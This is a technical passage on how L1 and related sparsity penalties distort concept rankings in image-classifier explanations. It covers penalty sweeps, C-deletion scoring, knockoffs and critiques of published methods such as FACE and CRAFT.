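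If two concepts have identical coefficients in every image, the data don't determine how to divide the weight between them. Weights of 0.95 and 0 give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty as weights of 0.50 and 0.45. The software returns one of many equally good solutions, so the order of the two concepts is arbitrary. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, observe that L1 tends to keep only one variable from a highly correlated group, and that which one it keeps is arbitrary.

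The choice between two near-duplicate concepts depends on noise. Suppose the weights of concepts 1 and 2 above are estimated from 1,000 images, and the error in y has a standard deviation of 1. The estimated difference between the weights then has a standard error of 0.20, four times the true difference of 0.05, so concept 2 would rank ahead of concept 1 in about 40% of such samples. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference would take about 64,000 images.

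A tester can detect this by refitting the model on random halves of the data. If two correlated concepts keep swapping ranks, their order isn't reliable, and it makes more sense to delete them together.

Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to keep such groups together. Its squared term penalizes an uneven split more than an even one: 0.95² + 0² is 0.90, while 0.475² + 0.475² is 0.45. Identical concepts therefore get identical weights. For correlated concepts whose weights have the same sign, Zou and Hastie prove that the difference between the weights is at most proportional to √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, a limit that shrinks as the correlation ρ rises.

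In the three-concept example with λ = 0.25 and λ₂ = 0.1, the elastic net gives weights of 0.338, 0.322 and 0.318. It makes the pair, concepts 1 and 2, more stable and shrinks the gap between them from 0.05 to 0.017. But it ranks the independent concept 3 third, whereas L1 alone ranks it second at this λ. Concept 3 drops to third at λ = 0.242 with the elastic net, compared with 0.308 with L1 alone.

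The elastic net shrinks weights twice, once through each penalty. Zou and Hastie correct for this by multiplying all weights by 1 + λ₂. The correction improves predictions but can't change the ranking, because every weight grows by the same factor.

They also point out that an L1 penalty can't select more variables than there are examples. This limit could matter when a dictionary has several thousand concept phrases and there are only a few hundred labelled images.

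### When L1 selects the right concepts

All three concepts in the example affect the logit, so L1 could only make the mistake of dropping one. It can also keep a concept that has no effect. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found the condition that decides whether L1 can avoid this. They call it the irrepresentable condition, and a tester could check it as follows:

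1. Take a concept with a true weight of zero and predict its coefficient from the coefficients of the relevant concepts, using ordinary regression.
2. Give each of the resulting regression weights a plus if the relevant concept's true weight is positive and a minus if it is negative.
3. Add them up. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1.

The condition must hold for every irrelevant concept. If it does, the probability that L1 selects exactly the right concepts, with the right signs, approaches 1 as the data grow. If it fails, the probability doesn't approach 1 for any choice of λ. (Zhao and Yu's proof has a small gap at the boundary, and they prove the second half only for a fixed number of variables.)

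Their simplest example has two independent relevant variables with weights 2 and 3. A third variable has no effect, but it equals ⅔ of the first plus ⅔ of the second plus some noise. These two coefficients sum to 4/3, so the condition fails. With unlimited data, the loss function above gives the following weights.

| λ | Relevant, true weight 2 | Relevant, true weight 3 | Irrelevant, true weight 0 |
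|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

Above λ = 0.5, the irrelevant variable ranks first. One unit of its weight replaces ⅔ of a unit on each of the two relevant variables, or 4/3 units in total, so using it reduces the penalty. According to Zhao and Yu, the problem arises because L1 shrinks the relevant weights too much and the irrelevant variable makes up for the loss. In a concept dictionary, a broad concept such as "dog" could displace "fur" and "muzzle" in the same way.

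If the first weight is −2 instead of 2, the total in step 3 is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0 and L1 correctly leaves the third variable out. So with the same dictionary, L1 can select the right variables for one class and the wrong ones for another.

Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices and counted how often the condition held. In the table, all relevant variables have positive weights.

| Share of variables that are relevant | 8 variables | 32 variables | 256 variables |
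|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 100% | 83.1% | 19.5% |
| One quarter | 72.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| One half | 33.8% | 1.3% | 0% |

The condition can fail even without large correlations, because several small ones can add up to more than 1. In these matrices, the typical correlation with 32 variables is only about 0.18. The percentages don't apply to real dictionaries, whose correlations aren't random. The condition always holds if the concepts are uncorrelated or only one is relevant. It also holds if every pair has the same positive correlation, as long as that correlation isn't too close to 1.

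Zhao and Yu generated 100 random datasets, each with 32 variables, of which five were relevant, and fitted an L1-penalized regression to each one 1,000 times, with new noise each time. For each run, they checked whether any value of λ gave a model with the right variables and signs. Nearly every run had such a value when the condition held comfortably, and almost no run did when it clearly failed, so tuning λ can't make up for a badly correlated dictionary.

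Meeting the irrepresentable condition only guards against selecting irrelevant concepts. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) notes that the true weights must also exceed a minimum size to avoid missing relevant ones. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) says that the condition is hard to meet when there are many variables, which helps explain why L1 tends to select many false positives.

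In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) found such false positives with image concepts. They generated artificial class labels from a few of the concepts learned from photographs of faces, so they knew which concepts mattered. Selecting every concept with a non-zero L1 weight produced many false positives when λ was small. In most of their settings, the share of false positives exceeded their 10% limit.

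Their alternative gives every concept a "knockoff", an artificial variable that imitates the concept's correlations but carries no additional information about the class. They fit an L1 model to the concepts and the knockoffs together, and keep a concept only if its weight exceeds its knockoff's by a large enough margin. This kept false positives below 10%.

On real tasks, the knockoff test still selected more than 80% of the concepts. Almost every learned concept had some relation to the class, so few had a true weight of zero. Xu and colleagues then added an L1 penalty on the class weights while the network was learning its concepts, and the test selected fewer. A penalty at that stage changes the learned concepts as well as their weights, so the rankings with and without it cover different concepts.

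### Refitting the survivors

A common repair is to use L1 only to choose the concepts, then refit their weights without a penalty. *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008) recommends L1 as a filter because the models it produces across values of λ usually include one with all the relevant variables plus some irrelevant ones. Similarly, after training a model with gates, Panousis and Marcos freeze the matrix that computes the gates and retrain the class weights.

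Refitting removes the shrinkage. At λ = 0.40 in the three-concept example, all three concepts keep nonzero weights and L1 ranks them 1, 2, 3. Refitting restores the weights of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.60 and the correct order of 3, 1, 2.

But refitting can't restore a concept that L1 has dropped. At λ = 0.70, L1 keeps only concepts 1 and 2. The most important concept is still missing after refitting, although the weights of concepts 1 and 2 are then exactly right.

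Refitting can also give a wrongly selected concept a large weight. At λ = 1 in Zhao and Yu's example, L1 drops the first relevant variable. The refitted weights are 1.4 for the other relevant variable and 2.4 for the irrelevant one, which now substitutes for the dropped variable. The irrelevant variable still ranks first, and the lack of shrinkage may make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

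A hard limit on the number of weights selects different concepts than L1 does. If the model may keep only two of the three concepts, concepts 1 and 3 give the smallest squared error, because concept 1 can reproduce most of concept 2's effect. When L1 leaves two concepts, they are 1 and 2. The hard limit also changes the ranking, because taking over much of concept 2's effect raises concept 1's weight to 0.93, ahead of concept 3 at 0.60.

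The adaptive lasso gives each concept its own penalty, which is smaller if an initial fit gave the concept a large weight. When each penalty is λ divided by the concept's true weight, the adaptive lasso also keeps concepts 1 and 3 for λ between 0.14 and 0.36. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) reports that using the adaptive lasso, or removing small weights and refitting, can often improve selection under much weaker conditions than the irrepresentable condition.

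If a ranking comes from an L1-penalised model, the tester can refit the concepts with nonzero weights without the penalty and compare the two rankings. Shrinkage caused any difference between them. To look for selection errors, the tester must compare the concepts L1 kept with an unpenalised model that includes every concept.

### Shrinkage in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty shrinks coefficients instead of class weights. Its training balances reconstruction error against λ times the sum of the coefficients. If one concept direction of length 1 is present with strength u, the best coefficient is u − λ, by the same derivation as before. The autoencoder therefore underestimates every concept it detects. With λ = 0.5, a coefficient of 10 shrinks by 5% and a coefficient of 1 shrinks by half.

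Each direction's length has to stay fixed during training. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening its directions, without making the coefficients any sparser.

*SCoCCA* applies an L1 penalty directly to each image's coefficients. It keeps the dictionary fixed and repeatedly adjusts the coefficients slightly to reduce the reconstruction error, then soft-thresholds them, until they converge.

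The table shows the effect of such a penalty on the St Bernard photograph when the other term in the objective is half the squared reconstruction error. The fur and muzzle directions overlap, so their coefficients each lose only λ/3, while the grass coefficient loses λ. The class weights stay at 1.5, 2.5 and 0.1.

| λ | Coefficients: fur, muzzle, grass | Contributions: fur, muzzle, grass | Logit |
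|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 4 | 3.0, 2.5, 0.4 | 5.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 2.25, 1.25, 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.5, 0, 0.1 | 1.6 |

At λ = 3, the muzzle has disappeared and ranks below the grass, although it originally contributed six times as much. The penalty ignores class weights, so it can eliminate a small coefficient even when its weight is large. Shrinkage also lowers the start of the deletion curve, here from 5.9 to 1.6.

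A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty. For each input it keeps the k largest coefficients, without shrinking them, and sets the rest to zero. But it still selects by coefficient size, so with k = 2 it would keep grass and fur in the St Bernard photograph and drop the muzzle. If the other coefficients stay the same, the logit falls to 3.4. If the autoencoder adjusts them to rebuild the activation as well as possible, the fur coefficient rises to 2.5 and the logit to 4.15, and some of the muzzle's effect is then attributed to fur.

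The limit k is also the same for simple and complicated images, so a simple image may keep concepts that hardly matter while a complicated one loses important concepts.

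## Choosing the penalty strength: fewer active concepts against reliable scores

A stronger penalty gives a shorter list of concepts, but the list may be in the wrong order. To find how short the list can get before its order becomes wrong, a tester runs a sweep, fitting the sparse model at many values of λ and comparing the results.

Direct evidence on this trade-off is hard to find. The studies below vary a penalty or a limit and measure accuracy, the number of active concepts or the match with named concepts, but none deletes concepts from an original model at each value of λ. Bhusal and colleagues varied a penalty in FACE, but that penalty controls how well the rebuilt activations preserve predictions, not how many concepts are active. Worked examples provide the main support for the procedure here, and the experiments support it only indirectly.

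### Running the sweep

The sweep compares an original model with sparse models that approximate it using the same concepts. The original can be a classifier's head or a concept bottleneck model trained without a penalty.

1. Fix the dictionary and standardise the coefficients. If the dictionary changes with λ, the rankings cover different concepts.
2. Divide the images into three sets, for fitting the sparse models, choosing λ and measuring the final result.
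3. Measure the C-deletion score of the original model in its own order and in random orders.
4. Choose the values of λ. With squared error and an L1 penalty, all weights are zero once λ reaches the largest absolute covariance between a concept's coefficient and the logit. Start there and go down in equal ratios, for example in 20 steps to a thousandth of that value, then add λ = 0.
5. At each value, fit the sparse model on several random halves of the fitting images. If training itself involves randomness, also repeat it with different seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices.
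6. For each fit, record its agreement with the original model, the number of active concepts, and the C-deletion score of the original model in the sparse model's order. Then compare the rankings across fits.

Agreement here means that the two models give similar outputs, such as the same predicted class or strongly correlated logits. Accuracy against the true labels can't replace it, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

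The fit at λ = 0 shows how much restricting a model to the concept set reduces its performance before any penalty applies. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, measured this reduction for detectors that separate photographs from AI-generated images. A linear detector that used CLIP's full image representation reached an AUC of 0.921, while one that used only 168 named photographic cues, such as "sharp detail" or "heavy vignetting", reached 0.834. A tester who compared a sparse version of the second detector only with the first would wrongly attribute the loss from the limited vocabulary to the penalty.

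### Deleting from the original model

The sparse model has its own logit, so a tester could also delete concepts from that model, but this can make a bad ranking look good.

In the earlier example, three concepts have true weights of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.60, and all three coefficients are 1 in the image. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.40 moves concept 3 from first to last in the ranking. Dividing each area under the deletion curve by its starting score allows comparison between models with different logits. A lower result is still better, and random deletion orders average 0.5.

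| Model the tester deletes from | Order | Logit along the curve | Area ÷ starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Its own: 3, 1, 2 | 1.55, 0.95, 0.45, 0 | 0.468 |
| Penalised | Its own: 1, 2, 3 | 0.740, 0.445, 0.200, 0 | 0.457 |
| Original | The penalised model's: 1, 2, 3 | 1.55, 1.05, 0.60, 0 | 0.522 |

The penalised model gets a lower, and therefore better, score than the original when tested on its own logit, but its concept order does worse than a random one when the tester deletes concepts from the original. Its score is lower because its concepts contribute less equally. The last concept supplies 27% of the logit, compared with 29% in the original, so deleting the earlier concepts removes slightly more of the logit.

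The gap widens as the penalty grows. The next table also gives the correlation between the two models' logits across images.

| λ | Active weights | Correlation of logits | Penalised model in its own order | Original model in the penalised order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.475 | 0.468 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.995 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0.978 | 0.457 | 0.522 |
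| 0.60 | 2 | 0.842 | 0.308 | 0.522 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.505 |

A tester who looked only at the penalised model would choose λ = 0.90, where the score is 0.167, but the concept ranking from that setting is no better than chance for the original model.

High agreement between the two logits doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking either. At λ = 0.40, their correlation is 0.978, but the concept order is already worse than random. Concepts 1 and 2 nearly always rise and fall together, so the penalised model can predict the logit well even when its estimates of their individual contributions are wrong.

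The small improvement at λ = 0.90 comes from ties. Concepts 2 and 3 both have a weight of zero there, so their weights don't determine which to delete first, and 0.505 is the average over both possible orders. In a real test, the tester can delete the active concepts first and the rest in several random orders, then average the areas. With fewer active concepts, more of the order is random, so the score moves towards the random average.

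If the original model has a linear head and the score is the logit, no sparse ranking can do better than ranking concepts by their contributions in the original model. The sweep then measures how much deletion performance is lost by using a shorter list. At an earlier layer, ranking by contribution has no such guarantee, so a sparse ranking could do better.

### Why few active concepts give a small area

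Suppose a sparse model has 100 concepts and only five have non-zero contributions. The tester deletes those five first. Let the score start at 1, never rise above 1 and reach zero after the fifth deletion. Even if it stays at 1 until then, the trapezoid rule gives an area of

(½ + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 0.045

No order of the five concepts can therefore score above 0.045. If each contributes 0.2, every order scores 0.025. A linear model with 100 equal contributions would score 0.5 in every order. The difference between 0.025 and 0.5 comes entirely from the number of active concepts and does not reflect the quality of either ranking.

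With m active concepts out of k, the upper limit is (m − ½)/k, so a penalty sweep that deletes concepts from each sparse model tends to favour the strongest penalty. Dividing by the number of active concepts instead of all 100 removes most of this advantage. With a linear head and the logit as the score, random orders of the five active concepts then average 0.5. The tester can also compare the ranking with random orders of the same five.

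Deleting from the original model avoids the problem because that model still contains the concepts the penalty dropped. Suppose the five concepts each supply 6% of the original logit, and the other 95 share the remaining 70% equally. After five deletions, that logit is still at 70% of its starting value, and the full area is 0.375 instead of 0.025.

### What to count as an active concept

The number of active concepts, which seems the easiest thing to record, can make an explanation look much simpler than it is. Willi and colleagues found this with a concept model that multiplies each of CLIP's concept scores by a gate, which the penalty pushes closed, and a classifier weight. They trained the model with five seeds at each of five penalty strengths.

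| Penalty strength | Active gates per image | Largest classifier weight | Detection (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.6 | 6 | 0.84 |
| 0.0001 | 13.7 | 13 | 0.88 |
| 0.0003 | 6.7 | 21 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 32 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 51 | 0.84 |

Mean average precision measures how well the model ranks synthetic images above real ones, and a perfect score is 1. It barely changed while the average number of active gates per image fell from 72.6 to 0.2. An average of 0.2 means that at least 80% of images had no active gate, so their lists of active concepts would have been empty.

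Willi and colleagues explain that larger weights make up for the closed gates. Gates below the cut-off for "active" may still let some of the concept score through. For the same concept score, a gate that is 10% open with a weight of 51 contributes as much as a gate that is 85% open with a weight of 6. They therefore advise against using the number of active concepts to measure how complex the explanation is, and recommend penalties between 0.0001 and 0.0003.

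A penalty on the gates does not stop the classifier from increasing its weights. An L1 penalty on the class weights penalises these increases, but the concept scores may grow instead if the model is still learning them. Standardising the coefficients of a fixed dictionary prevents this growth.

The number of effective concepts measures sparsity in concept bottleneck models with a sparse final layer. It is the average number of non-zero weights per class, and it lets a tester compare models at the same level of sparsity. But it doesn't account for the size of the weights or show how many concepts affect a particular image. For example, a class may have non-zero weights for 30 concepts when only five of them appear in the image.

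Panousis and Marcos count the active concepts in each image, calling a concept active if the size of its contribution exceeds a threshold. They tested several models on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 200 species and 312 annotated attributes. One was Label-Free CBM, which takes its concept scores from a vision-language model instead of labelled examples. Their figures give the following numbers of active contributions, rounded to whole concepts.

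| Active contributions per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32 | 74.2% |
| 19 | 73.5% |
| 5 | 39.1% |

Cutting the list from 32 concepts to 19 lost less than one percentage point, while cutting it from 19 to five lost 34. The number of concepts alone would not have shown where the list became too short.

The right threshold depends on the scale of the logit, which changes with λ. An alternative is to count how many concepts it takes to reach 90% of the summed absolute contributions. Multiplying every weight by the same factor doesn't change this count. In the St Bernard photograph the count is two, although all three concepts are active.

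### Whether repeated fits select the same concepts

A short list of concepts is of little use if another training run would produce a different one. Willi and colleagues compared the 30 top-ranked concepts across seeds at a penalty of 0.0001, where detection was best. The average Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in either list, was about 0.24, equivalent to two lists sharing about 12 of their 30 concepts. Detection and the average number of active gates hardly changed between seeds, so checking only those would have missed the change in rankings.

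The lists varied even though the task allowed a stable answer. The linear detector without gates learned almost the same direction with every seed, and the correlation between its cue profiles (how strongly each of the 168 cues goes with a higher score) was 0.991. Willi and colleagues therefore interpret families of related concepts in the sparse model instead of single concepts.

Panousis and Marcos also trained one of their models on CUB with five seeds. Accuracy and the share of selected concepts that were present in the image each varied by less than one percentage point. They concluded that their results were robust to training noise. That is fair for the averages, but the individual concepts could have differed as much as they did for Willi and colleagues.

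Comparing runs with different seeds can also make a ranking look too stable, because an L1-penalised linear model usually has only one solution for a given dataset, so a new seed gives the same weights. The sweep uses random halves of the data because only fitting to different samples can show how much the ranking depends on the sample.

Stability selection, a standard statistical method, turns these halves into a selection rule:

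1. Draw a random half of the images and fit the sparse model at each value of λ.
2. Repeat this, for example 100 times.
3. For each concept and each λ, compute the share of fits in which its weight is not zero.
4. Keep the concepts whose share exceeds a cut-off, such as 80%, at one or more values of λ.

If the model selects one near-duplicate, such as "nose", in half of the fits and another, such as "muzzle", in the other half, a cut-off of 80% would drop both, even though every fit contains one of them. The tester can avoid this by grouping strongly correlated concepts beforehand and counting how often the model selects any member of the group.

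Xu and colleagues recorded a similar selection frequency with their knockoff method. They predicted gender from photographs of faces, with ten runs at each penalty strength. Across all penalty strengths, the method most often chose concepts such as "no beard" and "wearing earrings", but it also chose "young" and "blond hair" with high probability. Xu and colleagues found these less plausible and suggested that the model might rely on biased features. A high selection frequency can't show whether a feature is biased, since a model can rely on a biased feature in every run.

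Accuracy rose with the sparsity penalty λ when the model used all its concepts, but sparsity may not be the cause, because Xu and colleagues always set the weight on prediction error to 100 times λ. As both weights grew, training put relatively less weight on learning the concepts themselves, so the model had more freedom to reshape them for the task. A sweep meant to show the effect of λ has to keep the other weights in the objective fixed.

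### How knockoffs limit the length of a list

The knockoff method controls the share of false discoveries, but its selection rule also sets a minimum length for the list. A concept wins if its absolute weight is larger than its knockoff's and loses if it is smaller. Xu and colleagues look for the smallest margin t that satisfies

(1 + number of concepts that lose by at least t) / (number of concepts that win by at least t) ≤ 0.1

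and select every concept that wins by at least t. A useless concept is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of losers estimates how many of the winners are false.

The numerator is at least 1 even if no concept loses. With a limit of 10% false discoveries, at least ten concepts therefore have to win, or the method selects none. A tester who wants a list of five would have to accept a limit of at least 20%.

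Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to a deletion test. They trained a network on coloured handwritten digits, varied the value of each learned concept, rebuilt the image, and counted how often a separate digit classifier changed its prediction. The knockoff method tended to select the concepts that changed more predictions. Without the sparsity penalty, it also selected colour and brightness, which are unrelated to which digit an image shows. In the example they show with the penalty, it selected only shape and width.

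This supports the idea that a penalty can remove irrelevant concepts, but it doesn't test the ranking at different values of λ. The penalty also changed the concepts, and the answers came from a classifier that didn't use the concepts.

### Matching concepts that people recognise

Some researchers choose the level of sparsity by comparing the selected concepts with human annotations. Panousis and Marcos propose a measure called Clarity, the harmonic mean of three numbers between 0 and 1:

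- sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive in an image
- precision, the share of active concepts that annotators marked as present
- accuracy of the class predictions

A harmonic mean stays low if any of its parts is low. In one experiment on CUB, only the K highest concept scores in each image were kept. These results are for a model that learned its concept scores from the annotations.

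| Concepts kept (K) | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.6% | 80.3% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 34.1% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 16 | 47.8% | 67.6% | 0.56 |
| 32 | 60.7% | 54.7% | 0.57 |
| 64 | 70.8% | 38.3% | 0.52 |

Clarity is highest at 32 concepts, which is a long list to read. The sparsity term does little to shorten it because, with 312 attributes, reducing K from 64 to 4 only raises sparsity from 0.80 to 0.99. Clarity therefore mainly balances accuracy against precision, and a tester who needs a short explanation has to limit its length separately.

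Precision measures whether a concept is in the picture, not whether the model's output depends on it. A model could list only attributes that the bird has and still rank them badly. Panousis and Marcos support Clarity with a study in which 50 people saw lists of concepts and judged whether the model's classification was right. Across eight models, the average trust score correlated with Clarity at 0.97. The study measures how convincing the explanations were, so it is evidence about plausibility, not faithfulness.

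The annotations can still reveal a problem that changing λ won't fix. Panousis and Marcos trained Post-Hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to an existing network, with three strengths of the elastic net and two balances between its L1 and L2 parts. Sparsity and accuracy changed considerably, but precision stayed at about 10–11%. Another of their models had a precision of 10.6% with almost every attribute active, so the attributes the penalty kept were hardly more likely to be present than randomly chosen ones.

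Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, made a similar comparison for TopK sparse autoencoders. They varied the limit on active units from 0.12% to 10% of the dictionary, using three vision networks and two image collections. They matched each unit to the named concept it correlated with most. For each image, they then used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure the overlap between the 20 strongest units and the 20 strongest concepts in a concept bottleneck model.

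The paper states that F1 improves with more active units, but its detailed results mostly show the opposite. In five of the six combinations, F1 was lower at the loosest limit on active units than at the tightest. For ResNet-50 on CUB, it fell from 0.099 to 0.074. Coverage, which measures how well the autoencoder's directions can be added together to rebuild the named ones, rose in all six.

Higher coverage is weak evidence for better concepts, because untrained autoencoders with random directions had far higher coverage than trained ones (0.65 against 0.25 for ResNet-50 on CUB). Rocchi and colleagues therefore warn against using coverage alone. They recommend an intermediate level of sparsity, but the tester would have to decide whether coverage or the overlap on individual images matters more. Each sparsity limit also used a newly trained dictionary, so the comparison can't show how sparsity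 affects the ranking of a fixed set of concepts.

The limit didn't always match the share of units that were active. In the ResNet-50 runs on CUB, a limit of 10% left only 3.6% of units active. Results from a sweep should therefore include the number of active concepts as well as the intended limit.

### Picking a value from the sweep

The tester can choose λ by ruling out values in turn, with limits set before looking at the results.

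1. Rule out values at which the sparse model no longer agrees with the original, for example if fewer than 95% of predictions match.
2. Rule out values at which the original model's C-deletion score in the sparse order is clearly worse than at λ = 0. The spread across random halves shows how large a difference could be noise.
3. Rule out values at which the top of the list keeps changing between fits.
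4. Of the values that remain, take the largest λ, which usually gives the fewest active concepts.

The 95% figure is an example, not an established standard. A tool that helps people find a classifier's mistakes may need a stricter limit than one that gives a rough idea of how the classifier works. After choosing λ, the tester measures the C-deletion score again on the third set of images. The score on the second set tends to look too good because it was used to choose λ.

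In the three-concept example, requiring a correlation of at least 0.95 between logits allows values of λ up to 0.40. If the C-deletion score may also be at most 0.01 worse than the original's 0.468, only 0 and 0.10 remain in the table, and neither removes a concept. The explanation should show all three concepts because their contributions are too similar for a shorter list to represent the model well.

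Refitting the active weights without a penalty can make a larger λ acceptable. Refitting restores the score to 0.468 at λ = 0.40, but not at λ = 0.60, where the penalty has removed concept 3.

Grouping the near-duplicates, concepts 1 and 2, works better here. Together they contribute 0.95 to the original logit, while concept 3 contributes 0.60. In the penalised model at λ = 0.40, these contributions are 0.54 and 0.20. The pair also ranks first at every other λ in the table, so deleting it as one concept gives the right order throughout the sweep.

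## Comparing C-deletion results between methods

A sweep over λ compares rankings of the same concepts in the same model. Published comparisons between methods differ in more than the ranking, because each method uses its own concepts and sometimes its own layer or test. The difference between two C-deletion scores reflects only the quality of the rankings if everything in this table matches.

| Keep the same | What can happen otherwise |
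|---|---|
| Concept dictionary | Some dictionaries give a steep curve even with a mediocre ranking |
| Number of concepts | The same few decisive concepts take up a smaller share of a longer curve |
| Layer | Scores tend to improve closer to the output |
| Recorded score and formula | Logit, probability and accuracy can favour different orders |
| Baseline | A mean baseline can change which concept matters most |
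| Images and classes | The same method can get a different score on other classes |

The dictionary is the hardest part to keep the same, because most new methods are designed to find new concepts. Suppose two dictionaries describe the same image, whose logit is 6. In dictionary A, the concepts contribute 3, 2 and 1, and the method ranks them correctly. In dictionary B, they contribute 5, 0.7 and 0.3, and the method swaps the last two.

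| | Dictionary A, correct order | Dictionary B, last two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Logit along the curve | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 6, 1, 0.7, 0 |
| Area (lower is better) | 2.33 | 1.57 |
| Best possible area | 2.33 | 1.43 |
| Mean of random orders | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Share of possible improvement | 100% | 91% |

B scores better even though its ranking is worse. The last row corrects for this by dividing each dictionary's improvement over random orders by the largest improvement possible for that dictionary. With a linear head and the logit as the score, the tester can calculate both reference values, for random orders and for the best order, from the contributions. At earlier layers the best order is unknown, but the tester can still apply the same scoring formulas to both dictionaries and compare each result with random orders.

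### FACE against CRAFT and ICE

FACE learns a dictionary V and coefficients U for one class by minimising

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ × KL(p ‖ q)

Each row of A is the activation of one image crop. The first term is the usual NMF reconstruction error. In the second term, p is the head's class probabilities on the real activations and q is its class probabilities on the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence adds up p × log(p/q) over the classes, so it is zero when the two predictions agree. If the head gives a class 90% on the real activation and 60% on the rebuilt one, and there is only one other class, the divergence is 0.23. The total change in the probabilities can't exceed √(2 × KL).

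Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and with ICE, an earlier method that applies NMF to a network's feature maps. They used a ResNet-34, 25 concepts per class and 10,000 correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes. C-deletion was 0.891 for FACE, 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE (higher is better in their formula). The three methods had different dictionaries, although the network and the number of concepts were the same.

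The KL term probably doesn't explain the whole gap in C-deletion scores between FACE and CRAFT. On these ImageNet images, FACE's average divergence was 0.220, only slightly below CRAFT's 0.240. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, FACE's divergence was much lower than CRAFT's (0.021 compared with 0.110), but their C-deletion scores differed by only 0.031.

### The Gini index

Bhusal and colleagues also measure how concentrated the importance scores are, using the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. They take the absolute scores of n concepts and sort them from smallest (s₁) to largest (sₙ):

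G = Σ (2i − n − 1)sᵢ / (n × Σ sᵢ)

G is 0 when all concepts are equally important and (n − 1)/n when one concept has all the importance. If m concepts share all the importance equally, G is 1 − m/n, so n(1 − G) gives a rough count of the important concepts.

The index is a measurement, not a sparsity penalty, and FACE's objective contains no such penalty.

The index also depends on the scoring formula. For the St Bernard photograph, it is 0.29 when calculated from the contributions (3.0, 2.5 and 0.4) and 0.38 when calculated from the Sobol indices of the same concepts. With a linear head, Sobol indices square the contributions, which makes the same explanation look more concentrated.

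The next table compares the ImageNet results. The third column shows how many of the 25 deletions leave the average image correctly classified. This number follows from the C-deletion formula if accuracy starts at 100%.

| Method | C-deletion | Deletions with a correct prediction | Gini index | Equally important concepts with that index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.891 | 1.8 | 0.895 | 2.6 |
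| CRAFT | 0.752 | 5.4 | 0.835 | 4.1 |
| ICE | 0.484 | 12.4 | 0.537 | 11.6 |

The two measures follow each other closely. FACE concentrates importance in so few concepts that accuracy collapses after about two deletions, so the order of the remaining concepts hardly affects the score. The C-deletion gap may therefore mostly reflect how concentrated importance is, as in the earlier example of a model with few active concepts.

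The factorisation's starting point can cause this concentration. Bhusal and colleagues initialise FACE with a singular value decomposition of the activations, and compared this with random initialisation on the class "Golf".

| Starting point | C-deletion | Gini index | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.39 | 0.68 | 1.49 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

The change of 0.53 in C-deletion is almost four times the gap between FACE and CRAFT on ImageNet. With 25 concepts, the maximum Gini index is 0.96, so an index of 0.95 means that a single concept holds nearly all the importance. For non-negative activations, the leading direction of a singular value decomposition is usually close to the average activation. FACE's top concept could therefore resemble the "always-on" concepts in FaCT, whose deletion damages every prediction. A tester can check whether the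 top concept's coefficient is non-zero in every image and, if so, repeat the test without deleting that concept.

### FACE's two sweeps

Bhusal and colleagues varied the KL strength λ from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10¹⁵. They report that on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a small λ such as 10⁻⁵ clearly improved C-deletion and C-insertion, while values above about 1,000 made both much worse. On CelebA, the scores kept improving up to about 10⁵. They suggest that matching the probabilities of four classes is easier than matching those of a thousand. The effect also varied by class, as results for "Church" and "Chainsaw" deteriorated at high λ but those for "Parachute" hardly changed.

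Their own KL divergences on ImageNet cast doubt on the benefit of a small λ. The average was 0.302 at every λ they list from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, then rose to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. A working penalty should lower the divergence, but this one seems to have had no effect at 10⁻⁵, the value they used for ImageNet when varying the number of concepts. At higher values, the optimisation seems to have failed.

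Other results in the paper suggest that the KL term does matter. FACE's divergence in the main ImageNet comparison was 0.220, lower than any value in the sweep. When Bhusal and colleagues replaced the KL term with squared error on the logits, C-deletion fell from 0.891 to 0.824, which wouldn't happen if the term had no influence. The evidence doesn't settle how much the KL term contributes.

The FACE experiments also tested a range of λ values to pick the best one for each dataset, with C-deletion among the measures considered. This gives FACE an advantage over methods without such a setting if the final scores come from the images used to choose λ.

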